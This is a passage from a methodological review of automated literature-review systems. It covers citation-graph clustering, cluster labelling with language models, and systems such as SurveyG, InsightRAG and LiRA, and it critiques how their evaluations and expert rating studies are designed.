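Here *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number of papers in the cluster, so the fraction is the number of possible pairs. γ works as a density threshold, and two clusters stay apart if the density of links between them is below γ. Each triangle has all three of its possible links, while the two triangles share only one of nine possible links. Separating them is therefore the best split for any γ between 1/9 and 1, regardless of how many papers are elsewhere in the network.

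To choose γ, Yoo ran Leiden with this score at eight values from 0.000001 to 0.01, on the network of 3.58 million papers that combined all three kinds of citation link. At the lowest value, one cluster contained about a quarter of the papers. At 0.005 and above, the clusters were too small to recognise as fields. Three values in between gave similar results, with 70,000 to 90,000 clusters each. Yoo picked 0.0001 by judgement, because its largest clusters were the easiest to name.

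The result was 73,477 clusters, which Yoo calls sub-fields. Yoo then ran Leiden again, with a γ of 0.01, inside each of the 1,896 sub-fields that had at least 200 papers. This produced 328,738 smaller clusters, which Yoo calls research agendas. Using 0.01 on the whole network had left more than 100,000 papers on their own. Splitting in two stages also suits a review, which has sections and subsections.

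### Whether grouping by text gives the same topics

A system could skip the citations and group papers by the similarity of their embeddings. Yoo tested whether this would produce the same clusters, using four embedding models and a sample of 1.6 million papers from the network. For each paper, Yoo found the papers in the same science with the most similar titles and abstracts and checked whether they were in the same citation cluster.

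| | Same sub-field | Same research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar paper | 61–68% | 36–44% |
| Top ten | 45–52% | 15–21% |
| Two papers picked at random | 0.2–2.6% | 0.01–0.05% |

Embeddings are far better than chance at both levels, but at the finer level they mostly find papers from other clusters. One paper covered ultraviolet observations of a type of young star. All ten of its nearest neighbours were about that type of star, but only one was from the same agenda. The others used X-rays, infrared light or other techniques, and built on different earlier work. Embeddings do much better when a paper's vocabulary is distinctive. For a paper on a named method of failure analysis, eight of the ten nearest neighbours were from its own agenda.

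Physics had the best match at the agenda level, at up to 32%, and biomedicine had the worst, at 8% to 12%, even though biomedical agendas have more distinctive words than those of any other field in the study. Yoo suggests that embeddings blur the names of particular drugs or molecules, so that papers on two cancer drugs look alike, but acknowledges that this explanation came after the results. SPECTER2, a model trained on citations between papers, had the lowest average at both levels.

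The figures for the top ten make embeddings look worse than they are. Agendas with more than one paper have 19 on average, and the test sample contained fewer than half of the papers in the network. A typical agenda would therefore have eight or nine papers in the sample, including the query, so even a perfect method couldn't fill the top ten with papers from the query's agenda. It is also unclear what the figures measure, since Yoo's formula scores only the paper at a given rank, while the text describes shares of the whole top ten. Neither problem affects the figure for the most similar paper, and even with the best models, that paper is outside the query's agenda more than half the time.

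A grouping that differs from the citation clusters is not always wrong. Yoo's benchmark assigns each paper to exactly one agenda, although many papers contribute to several, and Yoo lists this as a limitation of the study. A planner who wants to know how much street trees cool a city might prefer a single cluster of satellite, ground and simulation studies of that effect to three clusters based on who cites whom. The citation clusters would be a better starting point for a review about schools of thought.

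### Naming the clusters

SotA Lens, Cordeiro's method and software, leaves the researcher to name the clusters. After detecting them, the researcher reads representative papers from each and decides whether the cluster is a method, an application, a period or just a product of the search. In the trial on projecting images onto objects, Cordeiro kept the papers from 2010 to 2023 that formed the largest connected part of the network. These 986 papers, fewer than half of the full collection, formed sixteen clusters.

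Cordeiro named one cluster "Projector calibration", which is clearly a technical problem, and another "Extended reality in education", which is clearly an application. But he named two others "Projection mapping in health" and "Augmented and Spatial Augmented Reality in health", and gave another the same name as the subject of the whole review, "Dynamic Projection-Mapping". Either citing habits had divided one topic in two, or the names don't reflect the difference between the clusters. Cordeiro accepts that another reviewer might choose other names and says his should count as interpretation. Only one person named the clusters in this trial, so it can't show how much two reviewers would differ.

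Naming clusters by hand takes time, but a language model can do it in seconds. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) reports a manual evaluation in which descriptive labels identified the right cluster about as well as the "characteristic" labels of traditional bibliometrics, and were easier to read. The titles of highly cited papers were less reliable as labels, because such papers are often not typical of their clusters. The study checked the output of only one model by hand, on narrow topics within one discipline.

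A label of a few words is easier to get right than a paragraph. Chaomei Chen, who develops the mapping program CiteSpace, compared longer summaries by three models in a blog post, *Cluster Summarization* (Chen, 2025), and asked how to tell objectively which were the most reliable. In the largest attempt so far to answer that question, the model does progressively less of the work.

### Six ways to divide the work

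Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used the collections they had rebuilt from the search queries of 100 published bibliometric reviews, many of them on business subjects such as innovation, marketing and finance. The median collection held 492 papers. They also took each review's descriptions of its clusters. A review typically had five clusters, formed by bibliographic coupling.

They then applied Louvain to each collection, once with coupling links and once with direct citations. They adjusted the resolution until the number of clusters matched the number in the published review. A language model had to write a description of under 250 words for each cluster, in one of six set-ups, or pipelines:

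- **Blind:** the model receives only the search query and the number of clusters.
- **Corpus:** it also receives the titles and abstracts of all the papers, and has to form the clusters itself.
- **Corpus-select:** it has the same material but first picks the best papers for each cluster, then writes from those.
- **Labeled:** it receives all the papers already sorted into the Louvain clusters.
- **Labeled-select:** it receives the sorted papers and picks the best from each cluster before writing.
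- **Ranked:** it sees only ten papers from each Louvain cluster, the ones with the strongest links.

BERTScore measured how close the texts were in meaning to the published descriptions, using a language model's representation of the words. All six pipelines scored above 0.8, including the one that had seen no papers. The measure therefore does little to distinguish the best pipeline, and most of the argument rests on other measures.

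The main one is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same papers. It looks at every pair of papers and asks whether the two groupings agree on putting them together. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *p* the number that the first grouping puts together, *q* the number that the second puts together, and *a* the number that both do. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - pq/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q) - pq/N}$$

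The term *pq*/*N* is the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. The six-paper network has 15 pairs of papers, and the two triangles put 6 of them together. If C moves to the other cluster, the new grouping puts 7 pairs together, 4 of which are also together in the original. The index is then (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, because misplacing one paper lowers the index substantially when there are so few.

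A description isn't a grouping, so Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to derive one from it. They computed embeddings of the descriptions and of each paper's title and abstract, and assigned every paper to the description it resembled most. They then compared this grouping with the Louvain clusters. The medians were:

| Pipeline | Coupling | Direct citation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.05 | 0.11 |
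| Corpus | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Corpus-select | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Labeled | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Labeled-select | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ranked | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Published human text | 0.05 | not available |

Giving the model the papers helped a little, and giving it the clusters helped much more. For coupling, the full labelled clusters worked best. For direct citation, ten well-connected papers per cluster worked as well as using all the papers, perhaps because direct citations concentrate on a few central works. Every win rate reported for direct citation is a multiple of 5%, which fits a sample of 20 better than one of 100, so these results probably rest on fewer reviews.

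In checks on 20 of the reviews, the pattern held when the team replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed the prompt, used a different embedding model for scoring, or varied the number of papers per cluster from 10 to 40. They conclude that algorithms should form the clusters and language models should describe them.

### Whether the experiment supports that conclusion

The comparison on the adjusted Rand index is close to circular, because the index measures how closely the descriptions reproduce the Louvain clusters, and the last three pipelines receive those clusters as input. The corpus pipelines have to group the papers without them. A model that sorted the papers in a different but equally sensible way would get a low score.

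The index has little to do with quality, as the human result shows. Published authors scored 0.05, no better than a model that had seen no papers. They had written their descriptions for clusters from their own analyses, with their own collections and settings, but the test compared those descriptions with clusters that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez rebuilt later. The two researchers call the results "evidence of structural fidelity" and acknowledge that higher scores do not mean greater insight or scholarly value. They don't apply the same caution when they compare pipelines, where it matters just as much.

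Even the best scores are low, perhaps partly because the index depends on sorting papers by the similarity of their text. Yoo found that text embeddings recover citation clusters only in part, so an excellent description of a citation cluster would still match many papers from neighbouring clusters. The figure of 0.18 may therefore reflect the limits of the embeddings as much as the quality of the descriptions.

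The advantage of ready-made clusters shrinks on measures in the same experiment that don't use the Louvain clusters directly. The silhouette score measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether papers are closer in text to their own group than to the next closest group. With coupling, Corpus and Labeled both had a median of 0.04, so neither produced clearly separate groups. Semantic coverage measures how closely the descriptions match the sentences of the abstracts. With coupling, Labeled had the best median, at 0.45 against 0.41 for Corpus, but letting the model select papers first raised the Corpus median to 0.43. With direct citation, Corpus-select had the best coverage more often than any other pipeline.

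Modularity measures how many links fall inside clusters relative to chance. Louvain is designed to maximise it, so its clusters would be expected to score much higher than the model's. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez computed modularity for the groupings they had derived from the descriptions. With coupling links, the median was 0.17 for Labeled, which used ready-made clusters, and 0.15 for Corpus, in which the model formed its own. The model's clusters scored nearly as high even though they differed from Louvain's. With direct citations the gap was wider, at 0.30 to 0.24.

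Human judgments could have settled more than any of these scores, but the reported evaluation leaves out the comparison on which the conclusion depends. Two evaluators compared the descriptions for five reviews, 25 descriptions per pipeline, on whether they were coherent, specific, faithful to the evidence and useful. Both thought Ranked was the best of the pipelines with ready-made clusters and put Labeled slightly ahead of Labeled-select. They placed the published human descriptions below all three and above Blind, which they marked down for fabricated references. The paper does not report the evaluators' scores or where they placed the two corpus pipelines, in which the model had the papers and did its own grouping. It also does not report whether the evaluators knew the fields or knew which pipeline produced each text.

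Some support for grouping comes from a different task, scored by a measure that didn't depend on the clusters. *CE-GOCD* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. It collects the relevant part of a network of papers, methods and datasets, splits it into clusters with Louvain, and has a language model answer from each cluster and combine the answers. On 200 questions about language-processing research, the answers scored 0.80 for similarity to reference answers, compared with 0.76 when the model received the same network without the clusters. Removing the step that cleans the network before clustering had a much larger effect, lowering the score to 0.61. The gain from grouping is modest, and answering a question is a smaller task than organising a field.

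Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also argue that clusters from an algorithm are auditable, and this argument doesn't depend on their scores. Louvain and Leiden assign every paper in the network to a recorded cluster, and anyone with the same links, resolution and random seed can reproduce the clusters. When a model sorts 500 abstracts in one response and cites at most ten papers per cluster, as in the Corpus pipeline, a reader can't see which clusters the other 450 went into or whether the model used them at all.

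## Writing the review from the citation graph

Clusters show which papers belong together. To write a review, a system also has to decide how the topics relate, what order to put them in and which papers each sentence should cite. Recent systems differ mainly in how many of these decisions they make before the language model starts writing.

### Taxonomy first, text second

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HiReview*, proposed a method they called taxonomy-then-generation, which builds a tree of topics and then writes from it. Their system starts with a large citation network and looks for the part that fits the topic. It scores each paper's title against the topic with BM25 and adds a fraction α of the scores of all the papers linked to it:

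$$\tilde{R}(u, Q) = R(u, Q) + \alpha \sum_{v \in N(u)} R(v, Q)$$

Here *R*(*u*, *Q*) is the score of paper *u* for topic *Q*, and *N*(*u*) is the set of papers linked to *u*. Suppose α is 0.1. A study of canopy shade may score 0 on its own because it shares no words with the planner's question, but if it is linked to 20 papers that each score 5, its total is 10. A paper that scores 6 and has no links stays at 6. Because the formula adds the linked papers' scores instead of averaging them, any paper with many links also tends to score higher, such as a statistics textbook that a hundred of the relevant studies cite.

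The system keeps the highest-scoring papers and the links between them. It computes an embedding of each paper's title, and a neural network combines this with the embeddings of the linked papers to estimate which papers belong together. At the lowest level, a paper can be in several clusters, since one study may contribute to several topics. The process then repeats on the clusters, as in the Louvain method, but at these higher levels each cluster can have only one parent.

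The language model names the lowest clusters first and works upwards, then writes a summary for each topic at each level. A wrong name at the bottom can therefore distort the names above it. Titles are the only text used in retrieval and clustering, so a paper with an uninformative title depends on its citation links to be found and grouped correctly.

### The three layers of SurveyG

A topic tree doesn't show how a field developed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to show this with SurveyG, a system described in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation*. It expands the topic into keywords, collects about 1,500 candidate papers and narrows them to 300. A model summarises the papers from their full texts, with different templates for surveys, new methods, benchmarks and theory. If the system can't get the full text, it uses the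 abstract. It then links papers by citation, and each link's weight is the similarity between the two papers' summaries.

SurveyG then sorts the papers into three layers, starting with a score for each paper:

$$\text{trend score} = \frac{\text{citations}}{1 + \text{years since publication}}$$

The eight to ten papers with the highest scores form the foundation layer. A cut-off date, such as the start of 2025, divides the rest into a development layer of older papers and a frontier layer of newer ones. These names can be misleading. A paper with 2,100 citations after 20 years scores 100, while one with 240 citations after a year scores 120, so the recent paper could be placed in the foundation layer and the older one in the development layer.

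The system reads this graph in two directions. Within each layer, the Leiden algorithm finds clusters, and the model summarises each cluster and compares and criticises its methods. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez recommend roughly this division of labour, although here the model also splits each cluster into two or three subgroups.

The system follows links across the layers, from each foundation paper to development papers and then to frontier papers. The model first summarises the foundation and development papers together, then extends the summary with the frontier papers. For the city planner, one path might run from an early study of urban heat, through satellite measurements of parks, to this year's simulations of single streets.

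The search follows the strongest links first, but the published procedure sets no limit on how many papers it collects. The link weights therefore affect only the order in which it finds papers. In a well-connected field, paths from different foundation papers could include nearly the same studies and produce overlapping summaries.

### From summaries to a finished draft

Two agents turn the summaries into a review:

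1. The writing agent receives all the cluster and path summaries and drafts an outline with two levels of headings. Each subsection has a stated focus and the identifiers of one to three clusters or paths that support it.
2. The evaluation agent criticises the outline and the writing agent revises it, for up to three rounds.
3. The writing agent drafts each subsection, at least 400 words long, from the relevant summaries and papers. It cites papers by keys that match records in the database.
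4. The evaluation agent rates the draft on eight points, including depth and synthesis, and suggests searches for missing papers. The system runs these searches and the writing agent revises the text, again for up to three rounds.
5. A program joins the subsections.

A false key matches no record, so fabricated references are easy to catch, but unsupported claims are not.

A finished review has about 64,000 tokens and takes 28 to 38 minutes to produce. Collecting papers takes 20 to 25 minutes of that, and building and searching the graph takes about two. Each review costs $1.50 to $1.70 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

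### What the SurveyG tests can show

Nguyen and colleagues compared SurveyG with SurveyForge, an earlier system that models its outlines on human-written surveys. Both systems used the same language model and the same database. For each of ten computer-science topics, two experts scored ten anonymous reviews from each system. SurveyG won 64% of the comparisons and SurveyForge 36%. Each expert had 20 reviews to score, nearly a million words in total, so they probably didn't read every one closely.

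On outlines alone, SurveyG led by only 55% to 45%, although the graph should affect outlines most directly because they come straight from its summaries. Two of the four LLM judges also scored SurveyForge higher for structure. This may simply mean that human outlines are good models to copy, but it leaves open how much the graph helped to organise the reviews.

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ablations gave these scores out of 100:

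| Version of SurveyG | Coverage | Structure | Relevance | Synthesis | Critical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.7 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Without paths across layers | 89.8 | 84.8 | 93.9 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| Without clusters inside layers | 91.5 | 85.2 | 93.6 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Without revision by agents | 93.2 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 87.2 |

Removing the paths or the clusters hurt synthesis most, but each removal also took away a set of summaries, so the writing agent had less material. No version removed only the citation links. To measure what the links contributed, the team could have compared the full system with a version that kept the layers and both sets of summaries but linked papers only by similarity of content.

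The results on revision are also hard to reconcile. The average for structure, synthesis and critical analysis was 87.2 with no revision, 82.5 with one round and 90.6 with three. This would make one round worse than none, so differences of a few points between versions may mean little.

### Using authors' own descriptions

A citation link records that one paper cites another but not why. *InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the reason from the "Related Work" sections of papers, where authors group earlier studies and explain how their own work differs.

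InsightRAG starts from one seed paper and a definition of the topic. It first searches for papers that cite the seed, then works backward through the research those papers discuss. It follows a link only if it finds a passage in the citing paper that describes the cited work, and it adds a paper only if a model judges that the paper fits the topic. The graph stores the passage with each link, so it records whether the citing paper extends the cited work, criticises it or makes a comparison with it.

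The system then extracts the concepts that authors use to describe each paper. The weight *w*(*c*, *p*) is the number of citing papers that associate paper *p* with concept *c*. If three papers call a study "satellite measurement" and one calls it "urban planning", the weights are 3 and 1. From these, the system looks for a topic tree *T*, and an assignment *A* of each paper to one of its lowest topics, that maximise

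$$\sum_{c \in T} \sum_{p} w(c, p) + \sum_{p} w(A(p), p) - \lambda |T|$$

The first term rewards concepts that many authors use, and the second rewards putting each paper where other authors would put it. The last term subtracts a penalty λ for each topic in the tree. Finding the best tree takes too much computation for large collections, so a program builds a draft by choosing the best-supported concepts step by step, and a language model then revises it.

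The model writes each section at the lowest level of the tree from the papers assigned to that section, and can cite only those papers. Higher-level sections explain how the topics below them relate.

On ten computer-science topics, InsightRAG found 41% of the papers in the human reference lists, while no other system tested found more than 11%. The other systems didn't have the same search budget, and results on two topics varied with the choice of seed. In the ablations, coverage fell to 9% without the forward search and to 22% without the backward search, so following links in both directions mattered. These tests measured only which papers the system found, not how following links affected the review's text.

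Other results suggest that the pipeline mostly improved the references. Three LLM judges rated InsightRAG's reviews about the same as those of a plain language model without the pipeline, but only 55% of the plain model's references could be matched to real papers, compared with nearly all of InsightRAG's. Adequate support was found for 44% of the plain model's claims and 86% of InsightRAG's.

The authors' descriptions alone did not produce a good outline either. The draft tree scored 0.48 for outline quality before the language model revised it and 3.60 afterwards. The plain model's outlines scored 3.24.

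Six experts, three on each of two topics, compared the output of InsightRAG with that of SurveyGen, a 2025 system, without knowing which system had produced which. All six preferred InsightRAG's review, and five preferred its taxonomy. They found InsightRAG's categories closer to the problem and SurveyGen's more like a list. But the human surveys behind both topics were doctoral reports by members of the InsightRAG team, so these topics are a less independent test than the other eight would have been.

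### A graph of concepts instead of citations

The graph can link methods, tasks and datasets instead of papers. *STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts these items from abstracts. For each section of the outline, a planning model chooses between an ordinary embedding search and one of three structured queries. The first query lists all items of a type, such as datasets, and sorts them into categories. The second starts from a given item, such as the language model BERT, and finds the tasks researchers have used it for. The third finds pairs, such as model designs and the tasks they perform.

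The system merges the results into one growing graph. It then converts the relevant part into text that lists the items by category and states their relations, and gives this text to the writing model along with the abstracts. For 100 abstracts and 60 extracted items sorted in batches of 20, one such query takes 104 calls to a language model: 100 to extract the items, one to create the categories and three to sort the items.

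StructSurvey was tested with the cleanest comparison of any of these systems. Pedinotti and Santus ran it and a version of SurveyForge with the same language model, outline depth and writing procedure, and changed only the retrieval method. For each of 33 human-written surveys on language processing, both systems could use only the works that the survey cited. StructSurvey's reviews contained 45% of the words in the human surveys, compared with 42% for the SurveyForge version. Part of the gain came from length, since StructSurvey's reviews were about 7% longer.

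LLM judges scored StructSurvey slightly higher than the comparison system on depth and synthesis, by 0.14 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Both systems scored about 3.0 on critical analysis. An explicit graph of concepts helped the model arrange the material a little better but did not help it evaluate the material. The study had no expert raters, and because the graph contains no citations, the result can't be attributed to a citation network.

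### Citations for choosing papers

Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) developed *SurveyAgent-HKA* for computer science and medicine. It uses citations to choose papers but not to group them. The system first retrieves 200 papers with abstracts similar to the topic, then adds works that at least two of them cite. Bao and colleagues call this co-citation expansion, although it follows direct citations. This step can add the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, even though that paper's title and abstract don't mention large language models.

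The system groups the papers into six clusters by the embeddings of their abstracts. A model summarises each cluster and writes an outline, then improves it using the outlines of ten human-written surveys on related topics. For each section, the system searches again using the section title as the query. It ranks the results by relevance, academic influence and recent popularity, and keeps the top 50.

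If a PDF is available, a model condenses the full text into a "knowledge card" with entries for background, method, results and limitations. Otherwise the writing model gets only the abstract. The draft then goes through up to three rounds of revision, guided by a checklist of problems that peer reviewers raised about published surveys on similar topics. A review takes about 24 minutes to produce and costs between $1.25 and $1.64.

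One ablation isolates the effect of the citation links by removing the expansion step. The F1 score for matching human reference lists, which combines precision and recall, fell from 16.9% to 13.8% in computer science and from 19.4% to 16.7% in medicine. As with InsightRAG, the test covers the choice of papers, not the writing. The reviewers' checklist produced the largest measured gain in content. Without it, the generated review covered 44% of the human survey's key points in computer science, down from 54%.

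### Writing without a citation graph

LiRA, a system by Go and colleagues, uses no citation graph and relies on the language model to find the structure. Its outlining agent reads the abstracts or full texts of up to 50 references, drafts several outlines and merges them. For each subsection, the system retrieves up to a quarter of the references, choosing those closest to the subsection's description, and the writing agent writes about 1,000 words.

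In LiRA, the model cites each paper by its full title instead of a number, so the paper's subject stays in the text as the model writes. A program later converts the titles to numbers. Go and colleagues removed titles that matched no reference before scoring the reviews, so LiRA's citation score doesn't measure how often the model made up a title. The score, an F1 measure of how well the citations support the claims, was 0.76 for computer science and 0.73 across other fields, compared with 0.63 and 0.55 for AutoSurvey.

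Go and colleagues also tested MASS-Survey, which builds its outline from clusters of similar references. On computer-science topics, an LLM judge scored its structure 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for LiRA. The systems differ in other ways, but grouping papers before writing evidently doesn't guarantee a good outline.

| System | Links in the graph | What the writing model reads | Where references come from | Closest test of the links |
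|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyG | Citations, weighted by similarity | Summaries of full texts | Keys in the paper database | Removes paths or clusters, never citations alone |
| InsightRAG | Citations with authors' descriptions | Evidence on the section's own papers | A fixed list for each section | Removes a search direction; scores only the papers found |
| StructSurvey | Relations between concepts | Abstracts and part of the graph | Abstracts retrieved for each subsection | Replaces structured queries with ordinary search |
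| SurveyAgent-HKA | Citations, used only to choose papers | Cards from full texts, or abstracts | Up to 50 papers per section | Removes citation expansion; scores only the reference list |
| LiRA | None | Abstracts or full texts | Full titles, later numbered | Not applicable |

None of the four graph-based systems was tested against LiRA, and scores from different studies can't replace a direct comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that 88% of the claims in SurveyForge's reviews had adequate support. Lin and colleagues, who used different topics and a different method of checking, put the figure at 18%.

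### Listing, repetition and misleading names

A model that receives one summary per paper tends to write one passage per paper. Nguyen and colleagues published a sample subsection from SurveyG about systems that combine language models with search. Its main paragraph describes five systems in turn, each in two or three sentences, linked by phrases such as "Similarly" and "Another approach", but doesn't compare the systems' results. SurveyG's prompt for subsections includes a warning against sequential listing, but also an instruction to give each paper two or three sentences, which almost guarantees a list.

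Bao and colleagues often found the same weakness when they checked reviews from SurveyAgent-HKA by hand. Of the 74 problems they counted, 16 were thin discussion of open questions and 14 were a lack of comparison between papers. They attribute this partly to extracting information from each paper separately. If one study found that street trees cool the air by 2 °C and another found 0.5 °C, the difference may come from the time of day or the height of the sensors. A model can't work that out from summaries that omit these details.

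Sections repeat each other because these systems write many of them in parallel to save time, so the model drafts each one without access to the others. A shared outline helps only if its headings don't overlap. Bao and colleagues present a review of language models in information retrieval as an example of clear structure, but its headings overlap. "Model Interpretability and Transparency" appears under challenges, "Explainable LLMs in Information Retrieval" under current research and "Enhancing Model Explainability and Transparency" under future directions. Retrieval across text and images also has two subsections.

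LiRA's editing agent is meant to remove repetition between sections. In an ablation, the agent slightly improved coverage and relevance but made the results slightly worse overall. The ablation is weak evidence about repetition, because the LLM judge scored structure from the headings alone and could not have detected two sections that explained the same thing.

InsightRAG reduces one source of overlap by assigning each paper to a single section, but a section then can't cite a relevant paper assigned to the section next to it. InsightRAG's lowest-level topics contained fewer than four papers on average, and experts noticed that some adjacent subtopics didn't build on one another.

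Misleading names are harder to spot, since a heading can sound reasonable and still not fit the papers under it. Lin and colleagues measured how accurately each system placed papers under its headings. InsightRAG reached 75%, up from 26% for its draft tree before the language model revised it. SurveyGen scored 45%, AutoSurvey 16% and SurveyForge 13%.

A fixed number of clusters makes poor names more likely. Bao and colleagues found 13 cases of missing topics or sections, and they suggest that the six clusters sometimes hid small topics or merged distinct ones. A poor name also affects which papers their system finds next, because the section title becomes the next search query. If a cluster contains seven satellite studies and five on how trees lose water, and the model calls it "Satellite measurement of urban heat", the second search will bring in more satellite studies. The review may then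 omit the studies on water loss, even though the first search found them.

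## How expert ratings are designed and measured

The design of a rating study can affect its results. Bao and colleagues tested reviews by their system, SurveyAgent-HKA, in two ways. Thirty students rated how useful the reviews were, mostly giving them 3 or 4 out of 5. Five doctoral students compared the system's reviews with human-written surveys on the same topics, and the human surveys did clearly better. The two groups differed in experience, answered different questions and saw different texts, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

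### What the raters judge

Raters usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria with an explanation of what each score means. In tests of SurveyG, the criteria were coverage, structure, relevance, synthesis (combining studies into one account) and critical analysis (weighing their strengths and gaps). Other rubrics list readability, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyReview*, collected 1,630 peer reviewers' reports on 675 survey papers, about two thirds of them from F1000Research, which publishes its reviewers' reports. They sorted the comments into four dimensions. Readability is how clear and easy to follow the text is. Structure is the logical order of the sections and the transitions between them. Comprehensiveness is whether the survey cites the key works and avoids outdated or irrelevant ones. Criticalness is whether it offers analysis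 and new perspective beyond a summary of earlier work.

Annotators scored each reviewer's report on every dimension it mentioned, from −2 for strong criticism to 2 for strong praise, with no neutral value. The main purpose was to test automatic evaluators against human reviewers. About 71% of the scores were negative, but this doesn't mean most of the surveys were bad. Reviewers write largely to request changes, so a −1 can stand for a small complaint about a good paper.

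Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey-Bench*, wanted criteria for what they call academic value, as opposed to surface qualities such as fluent language, and drew up seven. The three sets overlap only in part:

| Question for the rater | SurveyG | SurveyReview | DeepSurvey-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it include what matters? | Coverage | Comprehensiveness | Dataset and metric coverage |
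| Is it well organised? | Structure | Structure | Classification and evolution of methods |
| Does it have a clear subject and keep to it? | Relevance | None | Clarity of objectives |
| Does it compare and evaluate studies? | Synthesis, critical analysis | Criticalness | In-depth comparison, critical analysis |
| Does it show what to study next? | None | None | Research gaps, future work |
| Is it easy to read? | None | Readability | None |
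| Are its claims true? | None | None | None |

The most serious gap is in the last row. SurveyG and DeepSurvey-Bench measure citation support separately, by automatic methods, so a review full of unsupported claims could still get high marks from their raters. Adding veracity to a rubric helps only if the raters open the cited papers, which takes far longer than reading the review. Some criteria also suit one discipline better than others. Coverage of datasets and metrics matters in computer science but would make little sense for a review of medieval history.

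The choice of criteria can change which reviews look best. On 40 generated surveys, the DeepSurvey-Bench scores for academic value correlated only weakly with those for content quality (0.36), outlines (0.24) and references (0.20). Language models gave most of these scores, so this is indirect evidence about experts. Nearly all the systems' average scores for content and outlines also fell between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5, and such a narrow range can easily produce a weak correlation.

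Adding up scores on separate criteria can hide a serious fault. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby, 2026), two experts in AI for education graded 20 reviews written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They used 15 criteria, from synthesis to reference formatting, each worth 1 to 5 points. All 20 totals were between 52 and 61 out of 75, and the team counted anything above 45 as good or excellent. One review on ethics and bias in educational AI scored 57, although it cited nothing by two leading researchers on the subject and included a sentence about the video game StarCraft. With 15 criteria, even a very low mark for coverage takes only a few points off the total. A minimum mark on the essential criteria would stop good formatting from making up for missing literature.

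### Marks or preferences

If raters all use the scale in the same way, their scores show roughly how good they think each review is. In a pairwise comparison, a rater instead reads two reviews of the same topic and picks the better one. Strict and lenient raters can then agree, because a strict rater judges both reviews equally harshly. But a preference doesn't show whether either review is good, and a system can win nearly every comparison against a weak rival.

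In the user study of SurveyAgent-HKA, Bao and colleagues offered ten generated computer-science reviews to 30 undergraduate, master's and doctoral students, who chose one or more on topics they knew. The students marked each review from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand the field quickly, find important papers, and learn about trends, limitations or future directions. The study produced 83 responses, about eight per review. The students gave slightly lower marks on the last of these three aspects than on the other two.

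The students had no other review to compare with, so it is hard to know whether 3 or 4 is a high mark. They might have given the same marks to a published survey or a good encyclopedia article. The reviews also covered topics the students already knew, so they could judge what a review got right but could only guess whether it would help a newcomer understand the field quickly. Because the 83 responses came from 30 people, they carry less weight than 83 independent opinions.

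For the pairwise test, the five doctoral students judged coverage, structure and relevance separately. They used written definitions to decide whether to record a win, a tie or a loss, and gave a short reason for each choice. They also compared the system's final reviews with its first drafts, and the final reviews did better on all three criteria. This supports the revision step, but the comparison with human surveys is more useful to a reader choosing what to read.

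A study can combine scoring with direct comparison by having the same rater mark both reviews of a topic. Chaudhry and colleagues did this to compare two ways of using Gemini. The long-context version received all its material at once, while the short-context version worked through the material in three rounds. The long-context reviews averaged 56.9 points and the short-context reviews 55.4. The long-context version scored higher on five topics, lower on four and the same on one. Its higher average came from three topics on which it led by six to eight points, so the data show no consistent advantage.

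### What the raters have in front of them

A human-written review gives raters a reference point, but the comparison depends on which review is used. The DeepSurvey-Bench tables use human-written surveys as an upper bound, with average scores of about 4.6 to 4.9. These surveys were selected using the same seven criteria, with a threshold of 4 out of 5, leaving only 178 of 446 candidates. They therefore probably outscore generated surveys by more than an ordinary published survey would.

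Raters can mark a whole review or one section at a time. Silva, Gouveia and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing*, used a rubric for the coverage and appropriateness of sections and subsections. They tested a system that can choose its papers from a citation network, using Langmuir films (layers one molecule thick) as the subject. Marking each section shows where a review fails, and raters can read a few pages more closely than a hundred-page review.

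Raters can notice some faults only if they see the whole text. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues (2025) had four specialists annotate a full review of cross-education written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cross-education is the gain in strength in an untrained limb when a person trains the opposite one. The specialists complained that the discussion section repeated interpretations from the results section. A rater who saw only one section could not have noticed this repetition, or known whether a topic missing from that section appeared in another.

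### Who counts as an expert, and how many are needed

Studies use the word "expert" loosely. The human evaluators for DeepSurvey-Bench were two doctoral students and one experienced researcher, all of whom had written surveys. Morrone and colleagues recruited recognised specialists in the exact subject of the review. A doctoral student in computer science can judge how well a review of almost any computing topic is organised, but will probably notice a missing paper only in their own area. For this reason, Bao and colleagues matched the topics in the pairwise test to each rater's background.

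More raters make an average mark more stable. If *r* is the correlation between two raters' marks, the usual estimate of the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If individual raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.67 for two raters, 0.75 for three and 0.83 for five, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they all overrate reviews with smooth prose, adding more raters raises the calculated reliability without reducing that shared error.

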